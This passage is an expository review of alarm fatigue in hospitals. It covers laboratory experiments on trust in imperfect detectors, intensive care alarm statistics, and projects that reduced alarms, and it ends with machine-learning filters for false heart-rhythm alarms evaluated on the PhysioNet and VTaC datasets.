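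*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested the prediction on 32 undergraduates. Each student used a joystick to track a moving target while also watching a gauge, and pressed a key if the needle left a permitted range. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and the range changed every 30 seconds. One group had no detector, and a second had a perfect one. The third group's detector flagged all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 safe trials. The fourth group's detector never gave a false alarm but flagged only 8 of the 40 failures. The experimenters told students in advance which kind of error to expect.

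| | No detector | Perfect | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | – | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| NPV | – | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Seconds to respond when a true alarm sounded | 0.91 (no alarm) | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Student's d' for failures | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

As Meyer predicted, students with the miss-prone detector responded to its alarms as fast as students with the perfect one but tracked the target less accurately, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge.

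False alarms hurt performance more than predicted. As expected, they slowed students' responses to true alarms, but by so much that the responses took longer than with no detector. They also hurt tracking while the detector was silent, even though its silence was always correct. Students with the false-alarm-prone detector could have ignored the gauge until the detector sounded, yet they tracked worse than students who had no detector.

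An eye-tracking experiment gives more direct evidence of where people look. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, had 39 student pilots fly a simulated drone, search for targets on the ground and watch gauges for ten system failures. With a perfect detector, pilots spent 5.7% of their viewing time on the gauges during quiet periods. The share was 18.6% with a miss-prone detector, 11.3% with a false-alarm-prone one and 13.0% with no detector. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone detector therefore watched the gauges hardly any less than those with no detector, although it missed only one failure in ten.

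When an alarm sounded while the pilots were busy inspecting a target, they took 4.5 seconds to look at the gauges with the perfect detector, 4.0 seconds with the one prone to misses and 16 seconds with the one prone to false alarms. Under the same workload, they caught 92% of failures with no detector, 58% with the detector prone to misses and 42% with the one prone to false alarms. With little else to do, all groups caught every failure. The groups were small, but the fall from 92% to 42% is large, given that the detector gave only three false alarms in the session. The pilots knew beforehand that it was prone to false alarms, so the instructions probably caused some of the distrust.

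Researchers disagree about how much the two kinds of trust, compliance and reliance, affect each other. Rice (2009) had people search aerial photographs for weapons and found that each kind of error reduced both, though false alarms mainly reduced compliance and misses mainly reduced reliance. Manzey and colleagues found no obvious crossover in any of their four experiments. In the first, students hardly ever overrode a green light when between 86% and 98% of green lights were correct (the NPV), even in the group where nine alarms in ten were false.

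That result is weaker evidence against a crossover than it may appear. Manzey and colleagues changed PPV and NPV together by changing the base rate, so the students who got the most false alarms also had the most trustworthy green lights. In the first experiment, students could show distrust of a green light only by sending an approved container for rework, whereas Dixon and colleagues could detect even a loss of concentration on another task. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design their experiments to settle the question.

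I would expect some crossover on the whole, at least from false alarms to reliance, but its size is uncertain.

 

If false alarms make nurses on wards distrust a monitor, the nurses may spend time watching it while it is quiet, as well as time answering the alarms.

Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms harm performance more than misses do. Wickens and Colcombe concluded nearly the opposite from work with a cockpit display of air traffic. Their detector gave four false alarms for every miss, which improved accuracy and performance on the other task. They considered miss-prone detectors harmful. Dixon and colleagues' false-alarm-prone detector was far more extreme, with 32 false alarms and no misses.

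The set-up used by Dixon and colleagues also made it unusually easy for students to catch failures that the alarm missed. The gauge was on the student's own screen, and after a failure its needle stayed out of range until the student noticed or the trial ended. A nurse who is with another patient can't glance at a monitor as easily, so a missed deterioration is likely to do more harm on a ward than a missed failure did in the laboratory.

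### When people can check an alarm

On most wards a nurse can look at the patient before deciding what to do. Manzey and colleagues added a similar option in their second experiment, with 80 students. A student could open an image that showed for certain whether the container was faulty. The check took about eight seconds, during which the student could not do any sums.

The cry wolf effect almost disappeared. Students checked nearly all alarms even when 90% were false, and nobody ignored nearly all of them. Their decisions about alarms were more accurate at low PPVs than at high ones (98% correct at a PPV of 10%, compared with 82% at 70%), because at high PPVs they often acted without checking. But checking took time, and students in the groups with a PPV of 50% or less completed about 61 chemical orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

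In the third experiment, with 60 students, the check took about 14 seconds. Students checked slightly less often, but the pattern was otherwise similar, and only 3 ignored more than 80% of alarms.

The fourth experiment kept the eight-second check but gave another 60 students a third task, opening and closing valves in the right order. At a PPV of 10%, students now ignored most alarms, and 3 of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90% of them. At 70%, students acted on most alarms without checking.

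| PPV | No check available | Eight-second check | Eight-second check and a third task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ignored most | Checked nearly all | Ignored most |
| 30% | Some students ignored nearly all, others answered some | Checked most | Checked most |
| 50% | Some students ignored nearly all, others answered some | Checked most | Checked most |
| 70% | Answered nearly all | Checked most | Answered most unchecked |
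| 90% | Answered nearly all | Answered most unchecked | Answered most unchecked |

The extra task also made students check green lights less often. When the NPV was 93%, they checked about 40% of them in the second experiment and about 9% in the fourth. A busy person may therefore ignore a true alarm from a detector that is usually wrong, and may also overlook an event that the detector has missed.

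This is more encouraging for hospitals than the first experiment, because it suggests that people will put up with a very low PPV if checking is quick and they have time. It also suggests that a threshold that works on a quiet shift can fail on a busy one. The experiments don't show how long a check can take before people stop checking. Lengthening the check from 8 to 14 seconds made little difference, but walking to another room and examining a patient can take minutes.

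The students were also more willing to risk acting on a false alarm than to risk ignoring a true one. They accepted a 10% chance of acting on a false alarm when the PPV was 90%, but preferred to check when the PPV was 10%, even though ignoring an alarm then carried the same 10% chance of error. Either error lost them two points, so the payoffs can't explain the difference. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people may see a miss as worse whatever the payoffs, or may find it easier to forgive themselves for following a detector than for ignoring it.

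In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications on the verification*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2016) tested whether the apparent stakes matter. They showed 72 students a blurred grid of nine digits for one second, along with a detector's verdict on whether it contained a 3. Students could give up 2 points to see the grid again for three seconds. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10, so a second look was worthwhile if it raised the chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points. The experimenters told half the students that the task was cancer screening and the other half that it was sorting two types of tissue.

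With a false-alarm-prone detector (PPV 60%, NPV 80%), students who thought they were screening for cancer often re-checked both kinds of verdict. Those who thought they were sorting tissue re-checked much less, although the points at stake were the same. The task description made no clear difference with the other two detectors, one prone to misses and the other right 80% of the time for either verdict.

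The experiment is also relevant to why false alarms might reduce reliance. Dixon and colleagues suggested that people notice false alarms more than misses and come to distrust the detector altogether. Wiczorek and Meyer lean towards the explanation that people fear missing something, and so stop trusting a reassuring verdict at the first sign of unreliability. Their students re-checked "no target" verdicts more often than "target" ones, even when both were equally accurate and equally visible on the screen. Wiczorek and Meyer urge caution, partly because students in the tissue-sorting version still had to look for a 3, which may have felt like searching for something dangerous anyway.

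### Alarms that state their own likelihood

A likelihood alarm, which Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz described in 1988, uses several grades to show how probable the event is, so that weak alarms no longer sound like strong ones. The imaginary detector can show what this would add. At its sensitive setting it raises 108 alarms per 1,000 windows, of which 9 are true. Two further thresholds would divide these alarms into three colours:

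| Signal | True alarms | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 5.9 | 9.9 | 37% |
| Amber | 1.8 | 25.7 | 7% |
| Yellow | 1.2 | 63.4 | 2% |

If a miss is 30 times as bad as a false alarm, an alarm is worth answering when its PPV is above about 3%. Nurses should then answer the red and amber alarms and could ignore the yellow ones, but they can't tell them apart if all 108 alarms sound alike.

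Suppose the staff have time to check only 60 of the 108 alarms. With two grades (alarm and silence), they would have to choose at random and would find 5.0 of the 10 events. With three grades (red, amber/yellow and silence), they could check every red alarm first and would find 7.4. With all four grades they would find 8.1, so the second extra grade adds much less than the first.

A single threshold set to produce exactly 60 alarms would do slightly better still, finding 8.3 events. Grading is therefore most useful when the time available changes from hour to hour, because a nurse can skip the yellow alarms during an emergency without anyone resetting the detector. This assumes that people answer the strongest alarms first and still answer some of the weaker ones. If they responded to amber and yellow alarms as the students did to alarms with a PPV of 10%, they would ignore most of those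 alarms and find little more than the 5.9 events flagged in red.

Manzey and colleagues report that in Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), likelihood alarms significantly improved people's decisions when no other information was available. Many students ignored a two-grade alarm in that same situation. It is less clear how much likelihood alarms help when people can check for themselves, as nurses usually can, because checking already removes much of the cry wolf effect. Wickens and Colcombe also called for more research on the benefits of likelihood alerts.

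### From students to hospital staff

The participants in the experiments by Manzey, Dixon, Wiczorek and their colleagues were students, and those in the drone experiment were student pilots. Nurses' clinical training and duty to their patients could make them answer more alarms than students do, but nurses who have heard false alarms for years might answer fewer.

In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, a block of 100 containers lasted about 13 minutes. The students' responses to high and low PPVs became more extreme from the first block to the second, so the experiment may have ended before their responses stabilised. It can't show whether months of false alarms would strengthen the effect, or whether nurses would learn to recognise the false ones.

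Real events were also far more common in these experiments than on a ward. Even in the group with the fewest faults, 5 of every 100 containers were faulty, so a student encountered a real fault every two or three minutes. Dixon and colleagues put a failure in half their trials. A nurse may wait weeks for a particular emergency, so she has little experience for judging the PPV. She also has no experimenter to give her a table of the detector's error rates.

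Answering an alarm in the chemical plant took only a click. Manzey and colleagues think this may have made them overestimate how readily people comply at high PPVs, because a real response usually takes much more work. They also suspect that equal penalties for both errors encouraged students to ignore alarms in the first experiment. People might ignore fewer alarms when a patient's life is at stake.

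The check was also unrealistically good because it always revealed the truth, while a bedside visit after a sepsis alert may not. Manzey and colleagues leave open how much uncertainty a check must remove for people to keep checking.

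## Alarm counts and incident reports from hospital monitors

Hospital monitors can store every alarm they raise, so researchers can study false alarms on real wards as well as in the laboratory. The log doesn't show which alarms were true, so someone has to check them against the recordings.

### A month in five intensive care units

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports on monitor alarms for all 461 adults in the five intensive care units of the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. The monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms that month. About 1.15 million concerned heart rhythm, 0.79 million were technical, and 0.61 million were for vital signs that crossed a limit. Most alarms appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 audible alarms per occupied bed per day,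 or about one every eight minutes.

The team could not judge 2.5 million alarms by hand, so it chose six kinds of rhythm alarm that the hospital considered important enough to sound aloud. Four nurses with doctorates judged all 12,671 of these, following a written protocol. For each alarm, they looked at ten seconds of the ECG from all seven available leads (each lead records the heart's electrical activity from a different angle), along with any blood pressure and blood oxygen traces. They called an asystole alarm false if, for example, a heartbeat was visible in any lead or the arterial pressure had not dropped. As a check, pairs of nurses judged the same 300 alarms and agreed on 95%.

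Overall, 88.8% of the alarms were false, but the share varied a great deal by type.

| Alarm | Meaning | Number | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | Chaotic activity without proper beats | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole | No heartbeat for 5 to 6 seconds | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | A run of fast beats from the lower chambers | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause | No heartbeat for 3 seconds | 2,239 | 88% |
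| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | A run of beats from the lower chambers at an ordinary rate | 4,361 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia | Slow beats from the lower chambers | 1,260 | 97% |

These alarms made up only about 3% of those that sounded, and the nurses did not judge any oxygen, breathing or blood pressure alarms. One patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal in six of the seven leads, accounted for 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms would also have been false, so that patient alone does not explain the result.

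The nurses reviewed only alarms. Their work gives a PPV (11% for the six types together) but no sensitivity, because a dangerous rhythm that the monitor missed left no alarm to review.

Only 9% of the false alarms studied by Drew and colleagues had a poor ECG signal, fewer than the researchers had expected. The usual advice to use fresh electrodes and clean the skin would therefore have prevented only some of the false alarms. Many seemed to come from a brief movement during an otherwise clean recording. Others occurred because the software did not use every lead. In 91% of the false asystole alarms, at least one lead showed an obvious heartbeat.

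Monitor settings also caused a great many alarms. One patient had persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, and an average heart rate of 130 to 135. Nobody raised the upper limit of 130 or silenced the repeated alarms for the irregular rhythm, and the monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days.

Many of the true alarms were of little use. Treatment guidelines recommend no drugs for accelerated ventricular rhythm, so none of its 224 true alarms was actionable. For ventricular tachycardia, 502 alarms were true, but 334 of those came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode automatically. Only 12 of the other 168 episodes lasted at least 30 seconds, the duration at which the guidelines call for treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. Counting false alarms, roughly one ventricular tachycardia alarm in 300 marked an episode long enough to call for treatment.

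### Why published shares of false alarms differ

Published figures for the share of alarms that are false or unnecessary range from about 70% to more than 99%. In *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, put the share of alarms that need no clinical intervention at 85% to 99%. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* gives nearly the same range, 86% to 99.5%, for "false" alarms, although an alarm can be accurate and still need no intervention.

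In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) assessed whether alarms at a children's hospital in Philadelphia were valid and whether they were actionable. They called an alarm valid if it correctly identified the patient's condition, and actionable if it also led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. In intensive care, 95% of heart-rate alarms were valid but only 1% were actionable, so the share counted as false alarms depends heavily on which measure a study uses.

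| Study | Alarms judged | What counted against an alarm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew and colleagues | Six rhythm alarms, adult intensive care | Wrong about the rhythm | 89% |
| Bonafide and colleagues | Clinical alarms, children's intensive care | Wrong about the patient's condition | 24% |
| Bonafide and colleagues | The same alarms | Not actionable | 87% |
| Bonafide and colleagues | Clinical alarms, children's ward | Wrong about the patient's condition | 61% |
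| Bonafide and colleagues | The same alarms | Not actionable | 99% |

The share of alarms that are actionable also depends on which types are counted. In the children's intensive care unit, 39% of oxygen alarms were actionable, compared with none of the 71 alarms for less serious rhythm problems. A study of oxygen alarms would therefore make the monitors look much better than a study of these rhythm alarms. Including technical alarms, which were nearly a third of the total at UCSF, would change the share again.

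The choice of patients also affects alarm counts. Drew and colleagues counted 187 alarms per bed per day, compared with 48 in MIMIC II, a research database from another hospital's intensive care units. The MIMIC II researchers had included only patients with a pressure line in an artery. Drew and colleagues suggest that these patients set off fewer alarms because doctors keep them sedated, so they move less. A few patients can also raise the average considerably. According to *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms*, between 9% and 25% of patients on ordinary wards produce most of the alarms.

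Some researchers use an alarm's duration to estimate whether it was warranted, instead of judging each alarm. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* counted 565,413 alarms, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less, and inferred that many were unwarranted. That may well be right, but a short alarm can also mean that a nurse acted quickly. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* describes this problem with its own log, in which 67% of the lower-priority oxygen alarms stopped without anyone silencing them. The log did not show whether the baby had recovered alone or a nurse had turned up the oxygen.

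### How quickly nurses respond

Bonafide and colleagues also studied whether nurses who had just heard many useless alarms responded more slowly to the next one. They filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours, with up to six small cameras covering the monitor, the patient, and the room's doors and windows. They measured how long the nurse took to enter the room or look in, and timed only alarms that could signal a life-threatening problem and that sounded while no clinician was in the room.

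The median response time to an alarm was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward, where a quarter of the alarms went unanswered for more than 22 minutes. The nurses received most alarms as text messages that gave only the room number and the word "monitor".

The researchers then grouped 647 of these alarms by how many non-actionable alarms the same patient had produced in the previous two hours: fewer than 30, 30 to 79, or at least 80. In both units, response times rose from each group to the next.

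Alarm fatigue is only one possible explanation for this. A nurse whose patient has set off 80 alarms may have learned that the child keeps kicking off the sensor, and may sensibly finish another task first. She may also have a heavier workload that day. Bonafide and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or severity of illness. Where possible, they also recruited nurses whose patients had the highest alarm rates, and they filmed only during the day on weekdays. Unlike in the laboratory experiments, whatever made a patient's monitor sound so often could also have affected how quickly the nurse came.

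A larger follow-up at the same hospital found no association between nurses' response time and the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours, which weakens the case for a short-term effect. The follow-up covered 38 nurses, 100 children and 551 hours of video, and the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study*. But responses slowed by about 15% an hour as the shift went on, which suggests ordinary tiredness.

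HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) overstates the follow-up's findings in its headline. Years of useless alarms may slow nurses down, but the researchers measured alarm exposure only over the previous two hours. Testing the long-term effect would require a comparison group of nurses with much less exposure.

In the follow-up, only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, and HealthDay reports that nurses reached those in about a minute on average. If so, the nurses had some way of recognising the serious alarms, perhaps from the type of alarm or from what they knew of the child. Effective sensitivity on that ward would then be much better than the ten-minute median response time suggests, although 50 events are too few to show how often nurses guess wrong.

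### Deaths linked to alarms

Nurses sometimes guess wrong or fail to notice an alarm. In 2010 a patient at a well-known medical centre had a cardiac arrest after several alarms for a low heart rate. Drew and colleagues report that nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them, and that federal investigators concluded alarm fatigue had contributed to the patient's death. The Joint Commission's 2013 alert describes another case, from the summer of 2010, in which a 60-year-old man was in intensive care after a falling branch injured his head. An alarm sounded as his heart rate rose and his oxygen fell, but staff came only about an hour later, when another alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing. He died several days later.

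The alert also gives totals from two databases. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, received reports of 566 alarm-related deaths between January 2005 and June 2010. The Joint Commission's own database recorded 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, and patients died in 80 of them.

These figures can't be converted into a rate because the databases have neither a reasonably complete count of events nor a count of the patients at risk. Most reporting to the Joint Commission is voluntary, and according to a footnote to the alert, no conclusions should be drawn about frequency or trends. If staff attribute a death to the patient's illness, an unanswered alarm may go unreported. Even when a death is classed as alarm-related, a faster response might not have saved the patient.

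Sources can also misreport the period a count covers. The press release for the alert, *Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013), placed the "more than 560" deaths in the FDA's database in a recent four-year period. That works out to about 140 reports a year, compared with about 103 using the dates in the alert itself.

The databases also leave out patients whom an alarm saved, so a hospital can't use them to decide whether its monitors should be more or less sensitive. They are better evidence of how things go wrong. Among the 98 events, the Joint Commission counted 36 in which someone had inappropriately turned an alarm off, 30 with an absent or inadequate alarm system, 25 in which the alarm was not audible everywhere, and 21 with improper settings. Some events had several causes. The Joint Commission calls alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor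 but gives no count. Fatigue could explain why someone turned an alarm off, but not why an alarm system was absent or inadequate.

The Joint Commission asked hospitals to list their devices with alarms, set suitable default limits for each area, decide when an alarm is unnecessary, and write rules for adjusting limits to individual patients. It did not set a maximum number of alarms. In 2014 it made alarm safety a National Patient Safety Goal, which required US hospitals to work on the problem, with further requirements due in 2016.

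### Reducing alarms with ordinary settings

A hospital can remove many alarms without machine learning by changing an alarm limit or making the monitor wait before it sounds. Dartmouth-Hitchcock's *Alarm Management* reports a recalculation from more than 150,000 hours of recordings from general wards. Lowering the oxygen limit from 88% to 80% would have removed 88% of the oxygen alarms, and a 15-second delay would have removed 71% of the rest. Together, they would have left about 1 oxygen alarm in 29. The recalculation can't show what happens to patients when nurses work with the new settings.

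Monitors can also average the oxygen reading over a longer period. This smooths out brief dips, but *Alarms, oxygen saturations, and SpO2 averaging time in the NICU* warns that it may hide real fluctuations too.

How long a monitor can safely wait before sounding an alarm depends on the event. Drew and colleagues calculated that a 10-second minimum for ventricular tachycardia would have removed 85% of the true alarms, nearly all of them for episodes that needed no treatment. They rejected a 30-second minimum as too extreme, although it would have matched the treatment guidelines. Every episode that lasted that long was a cardiac arrest, so staff would have lost half a minute in responding.

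Conditional alarm logic shortens the delay before an alarm when the reading is worse. Yang, Su and colleagues (2024) tried this in an intensive care unit and a heart unit at a children's hospital in Stanford, California, in *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Bedside Experience by Reducing Nonactionable Alarms*. They described the delays in an earlier poster, *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Care Provider, Patient and Family Experience* (2022). The main delays were 60 seconds for an oxygen saturation of 80% to 89%, 30 seconds for 70% to 79%, 15 seconds for 60% to 69%, and none below 60%.

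The median number of alarms per monitored patient-day fell by 75% in intensive care and 82% in the heart unit, and the reductions lasted two years. Yang and colleagues found no increase in emergency calls, urgent transfers or resuscitations. Nurses said they were better able to respond to alarms, but families did not report better sleep.

The conditional delays produced only part of the reduction. The hospital also changed the breathing-rate alarm so that it sounded only above 100 breaths a minute or when breathing had almost stopped. Most fast breathing therefore no longer set off the alarm, however long it lasted. A child breathing 80 times a minute, which is fast even for a newborn, would not trigger it. In the poster's preliminary figures, breathing alarms account for about two fifths of the reduction in intensive care.

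UCSF later tried a simpler change on two units, lowering the limit for its low-oxygen alarms from 92% to 88% saturation. Wendy Horton, a senior executive there, wrote in a column for Becker's Hospital Review that monitors had been producing 58 of these alarms per patient per day at the old limit. Staff found that in 70% of them the saturation never fell below 88%, and that waiting for 88% would delay detection by only 11 seconds. Horton reports 70% fewer alarms after the change, which would leave about 17 per patient per day.

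The 11 seconds can apply only to patients whose saturation later falls below 88%. A patient who stays at 89% for an hour would previously have set off an alarm but no longer does. Horton says that 70% of the old alarms never led to "true clinical deterioration", but the only test she describes is whether the saturation fell below 88%. The new alarm limit is also 88%, so by that test it can't miss any deterioration. The test doesn't show whether patients between 88% and 92% sometimes need help. Horton says UCSF was still monitoring patient outcomes.

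The 88% limit would also have different effects elsewhere. *Reducing the Frequency of Pulse Oximetry Alarms at a Children's Hospital* (2023) reports that 41% of the hospital's 1.12 million oxygen alarms during the baseline period occurred at readings of 88% or higher.

An intensive care unit at Rijnstate, a Dutch hospital, reduced its average from five alarms an hour to three, according to the trade publication ICT&health. Staff delayed the oxygen alarms and the medium-priority yellow alarms, and made the yellow alarms repeat less often. They also tried to delay the blue alarms, which include loose electrodes, but the number of blue alarms went up. In a second round, they stopped alarms for systolic arterial pressure and lowered the default limit for a slow heart rate. The unit became so quiet that nurses checked whether the settings were still correct, and found that they were.

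### Whether these projects could have detected harm

Rijnstate judged safety partly by the absence of new incident reports. This is weak evidence because staff don't report every incident, as the national databases show. The stable number of critical red alarms is somewhat more reassuring, but it doesn't show what happened to patients whose yellow alarms came later or not at all.

The Stanford project counted emergencies directly, but emergencies are rare. Suppose there is one resuscitation per 1,000 monitored patient-days (an invented figure). Yang and colleagues counted alarms over about 2,000 patient-days in each four-week period, which would include about two resuscitations. If the new settings doubled the risk, there would be about four, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling would require about 23,000 patient-days before the change and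 as many after it.

According to the poster, the team compared emergencies over a full year before and a full year after the change. At the same rate of monitoring, each year would include about 26,000 patient-days. A comparison of that size could probably detect a doubling of emergencies but would probably miss a 50% increase, which would require about 78,000 patient-days in each period. The COVID-19 pandemic also began between the first two alarm counts, so the patients may have differed. The results make a large increase in resuscitations unlikely, but a delay of up to a minute could harm a few children without showing up in the results.

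A small loss of sensitivity could still be worth accepting. Suppose staff answer 60% of alarms, and new settings miss 2% of the events the old ones would have flagged. Staff would need to answer just over 61% of the remaining alarms to help as many patients as before. That improvement seems easy with three quarters of the alarms gone, and the Stanford nurses' survey answers lend this some support. A hospital could check by timing its nurses' responses, as Bonafide and colleagues did with cameras, before and after the change.

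## Tests of algorithms that filter false heart-rhythm alarms

A filter takes an alarm that the monitor has already raised, analyses the recording from the preceding seconds to check whether the alarm is true, and either lets it sound or silences it. Longer delays and looser limits also reduce alarms, but without checking each one.

Like a person reviewing alarms, a filter can't find a dangerous rhythm that the monitor missed, so adding a filter can lower sensitivity but can't raise it. Patients benefit only if staff respond better to the alarms that remain.

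### Comparing the electrical trace with the pulse

Heart-rhythm alarms suit this approach because most patients in intensive care have a second signal that shows whether the heart is pumping blood. *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms Using Different Methods of Probability and Class Assignment* gives the example of an electrode falling off. The ECG then shows no heartbeats, just as it would in asystole. If the finger clip or the arterial line still shows a regular pulse, the heart is beating and the alarm is false.

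Ventricular tachycardia is harder to check. Its beats look unusually wide on the ECG, and a moving electrode can produce almost the same waves, as Lehman, Moody and colleagues explain in *VTaC*. Checking the pulse helps here too, because a loose electrode doesn't change the patient's blood pressure. But some patients keep a pulse during ventricular tachycardia, so a pulse doesn't prove the alarm false. Other fast rhythms can also produce wide beats, so a clean ECG recording may show a real problem that isn't ventricular tachycardia.

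The second signal can also be wrong. A flat pulse wave may mean that the heart has stopped or that the clip has slipped. Filters therefore estimate the quality of each signal and give less weight to a poor one. They may check, for example, whether the heart rate and blood pressure are physically plausible or how regularly the wave repeats.

### The 2015 PhysioNet challenge

PhysioNet, which publishes medical recordings for researchers, ran a competition in 2015 to build filters for false heart-rhythm alarms. It used 1,250 alarms of five kinds: asystole, extremely slow heart rate, extremely fast heart rate, ventricular tachycardia, and ventricular fibrillation or flutter. Competitors received 750 alarms to develop their filters, and the organisers kept the other 500 hidden for testing. The recordings came from four hospitals in the United States and Europe, according to *A contrastive learning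 approach for ICU false arrhythmia alarm reduction*, and each had two ECG leads and at least one pulse or pressure wave.

The organisers counted a silenced true alarm five times as heavily as a false alarm let through:

score = 100 × (true alarms kept + false alarms silenced) / (true alarms kept + false alarms silenced + false alarms let through + 5 × true alarms silenced)

In the first of two events, filters could use only data from the five minutes before the alarm. In the second, they could also use data from the 30 seconds after it. PhysioNet's *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU* (2015) gives the winning scores as 81.39 for the first event and 85.04 for the second.

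The extra 30 seconds mainly reduced the share of true alarms that were silenced. *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* reports that the winning algorithms silenced 88% of false alarms and 8% of true ones without the extra time, and 80% of false alarms and 1% of true ones with it. On a ward, however, waiting would delay the response to every true alarm, the same drawback as the 30-second minimum that Drew and colleagues rejected.

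### The VTaC benchmark

Ventricular tachycardia remained difficult after the challenge. *False arrhythmia alarm reduction in the intensive care unit* (2017) found that an improved version of an existing algorithm did much worse on ventricular tachycardia and slow heart rates than on the other three kinds of alarm. The challenge data included only 562 ventricular tachycardia alarms, too few to train a large neural network well.

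VTaC is a public set of 5,037 ventricular tachycardia alarms from three US hospitals, recorded on monitors from three manufacturers. At least two experts independently judged each alarm, and 1,441 (28.6%) were true. All the recordings include an ECG, 91% include a pulse wave from a finger clip, and 36% include arterial pressure. Lehman and colleagues set aside 482 alarms for testing, 137 true and 345 false.

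The experts' first two judgements conflicted on 21% of the 5,742 alarms they examined. Lehman and colleagues resolved about two thirds of these conflicts through discussion or a deciding vote. They dropped the rest, along with alarms that the experts finally judged uncertain or unreadable, for a total of 705 alarms, or about one in eight. A filter on a ward would have to handle such alarms too, so it could perform worse there than on VTaC.

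The share of true alarms in VTaC may also be unrealistically high. Only 13% of the ventricular tachycardia alarms studied by Drew and colleagues were true, although Lehman and colleagues say VTaC's share closely reflects real intensive care. One possible reason for the higher share is that VTaC includes at most five alarms from any recording, which limits the influence of patients who set off hundreds. A filter that keeps 96% of true alarms and silences 87% of false ones would have a PPV of about 75% on VTaC, but about 52% if only 13% of alarms were true.

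A true alarm in VTaC is also not necessarily an emergency. The experts called an alarm true if it marked at least five ventricular beats in a row at more than 100 beats a minute, and such a run can end within three seconds. VTaC has no detailed clinical information, so researchers can't tell which silenced alarms would have mattered to the patient.

### Setting a limit on wrongly silenced alarms

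Most filters come with an average error rate from past data. In the September 2026 preprint *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei instead let the user set a limit on one kind of error, and they test statistically whether the filter stays within it.

One neural network uses data from the ten seconds before an alarm to estimate the probability that the alarm is true. The system suppresses the alarm if the probability is very low, keeps it if the probability is high, and otherwise sends it to a person for review. The alarms sent for review resemble the middle grade of the likelihood alarms in the laboratory experiments.

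The user then sets an error budget. With a 5% budget, at most 5% of the *suppressed* alarms may be true. To check whether a threshold meets the budget, Syed and Yasaei apply it to alarms that the experts have judged but that were not used to train the network, and count how many it would suppress and how many of those are true.

A threshold can look safe by chance when the sample is small. If 5% of the alarms below a threshold were true, a sample of 20 would contain no true alarms 36% of the time (0.95^20). Syed and Yasaei therefore calculate an exact binomial bound, the highest error rate reasonably compatible with the number of true alarms in the sample. They accept the threshold only if this bound is no higher than the error rate they allow.

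Suppose researchers test one threshold and find no true alarms among the *n* it suppressed. If the real error rate, the share of suppressed alarms that are true, were 5%, the chance of this result would be 0.95ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, they need that chance to be at most 5%, which requires at least 59 suppressed alarms. If one of the suppressed alarms were true, they would need at least 93.

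The researchers try many policies (combinations of thresholds) on the same alarms and choose the one that suppresses the most false alarms. Trying more policies makes it more likely that an unsafe one passes by luck, so they divide the permitted 5% chance of a mistake by the number of policies.

| Policies tried | Permitted chance for each | Suppressed alarms needed if none is true |
|---|---|---|
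| 1 | 5% | 59 |
| 59 | 0.085% | 138 |
| 885 | 0.0056% | 191 |

The 885 policies combine 59 probability thresholds with 15 thresholds for a second score, which estimates how reliable the signals are. Syed and Yasaei expected this score to prevent mistakes on poor recordings. The score did not improve the results, and the stricter correction made it harder for any policy to pass.

The correction seems necessary. Syed and Yasaei divided VTaC into five parts, tested on each part in turn, and repeated this with three random starting points, for 15 runs. When they chose the loosest threshold whose observed error rate was within 5%, the error rate on new alarms exceeded 5% in 10 of the 15 runs. With the binomial bound but no correction, 3 of the 14 accepted thresholds had error rates above 5% on new alarms, and with both, none of the 14 did.

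The main result comes from the official VTaC test alarms and the 59 simpler policies. With a 5% budget, the system silenced an average of 74.8% of the false alarms and 1.5% of the true ones over three training runs. In the worst run, it silenced 256 of the 345 false alarms and 3 of the 137 true ones. On average, about 222 of the 482 alarms would remain for staff to hear or review, and about 61% of those would be true, compared with 28% before filtering.

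### Two ways of counting silenced true alarms

The 5% limit applies to the share of suppressed alarms that are true. A clinician is more likely to ask what share of true alarms the system suppresses. The two shares can be very different because they have different denominators.

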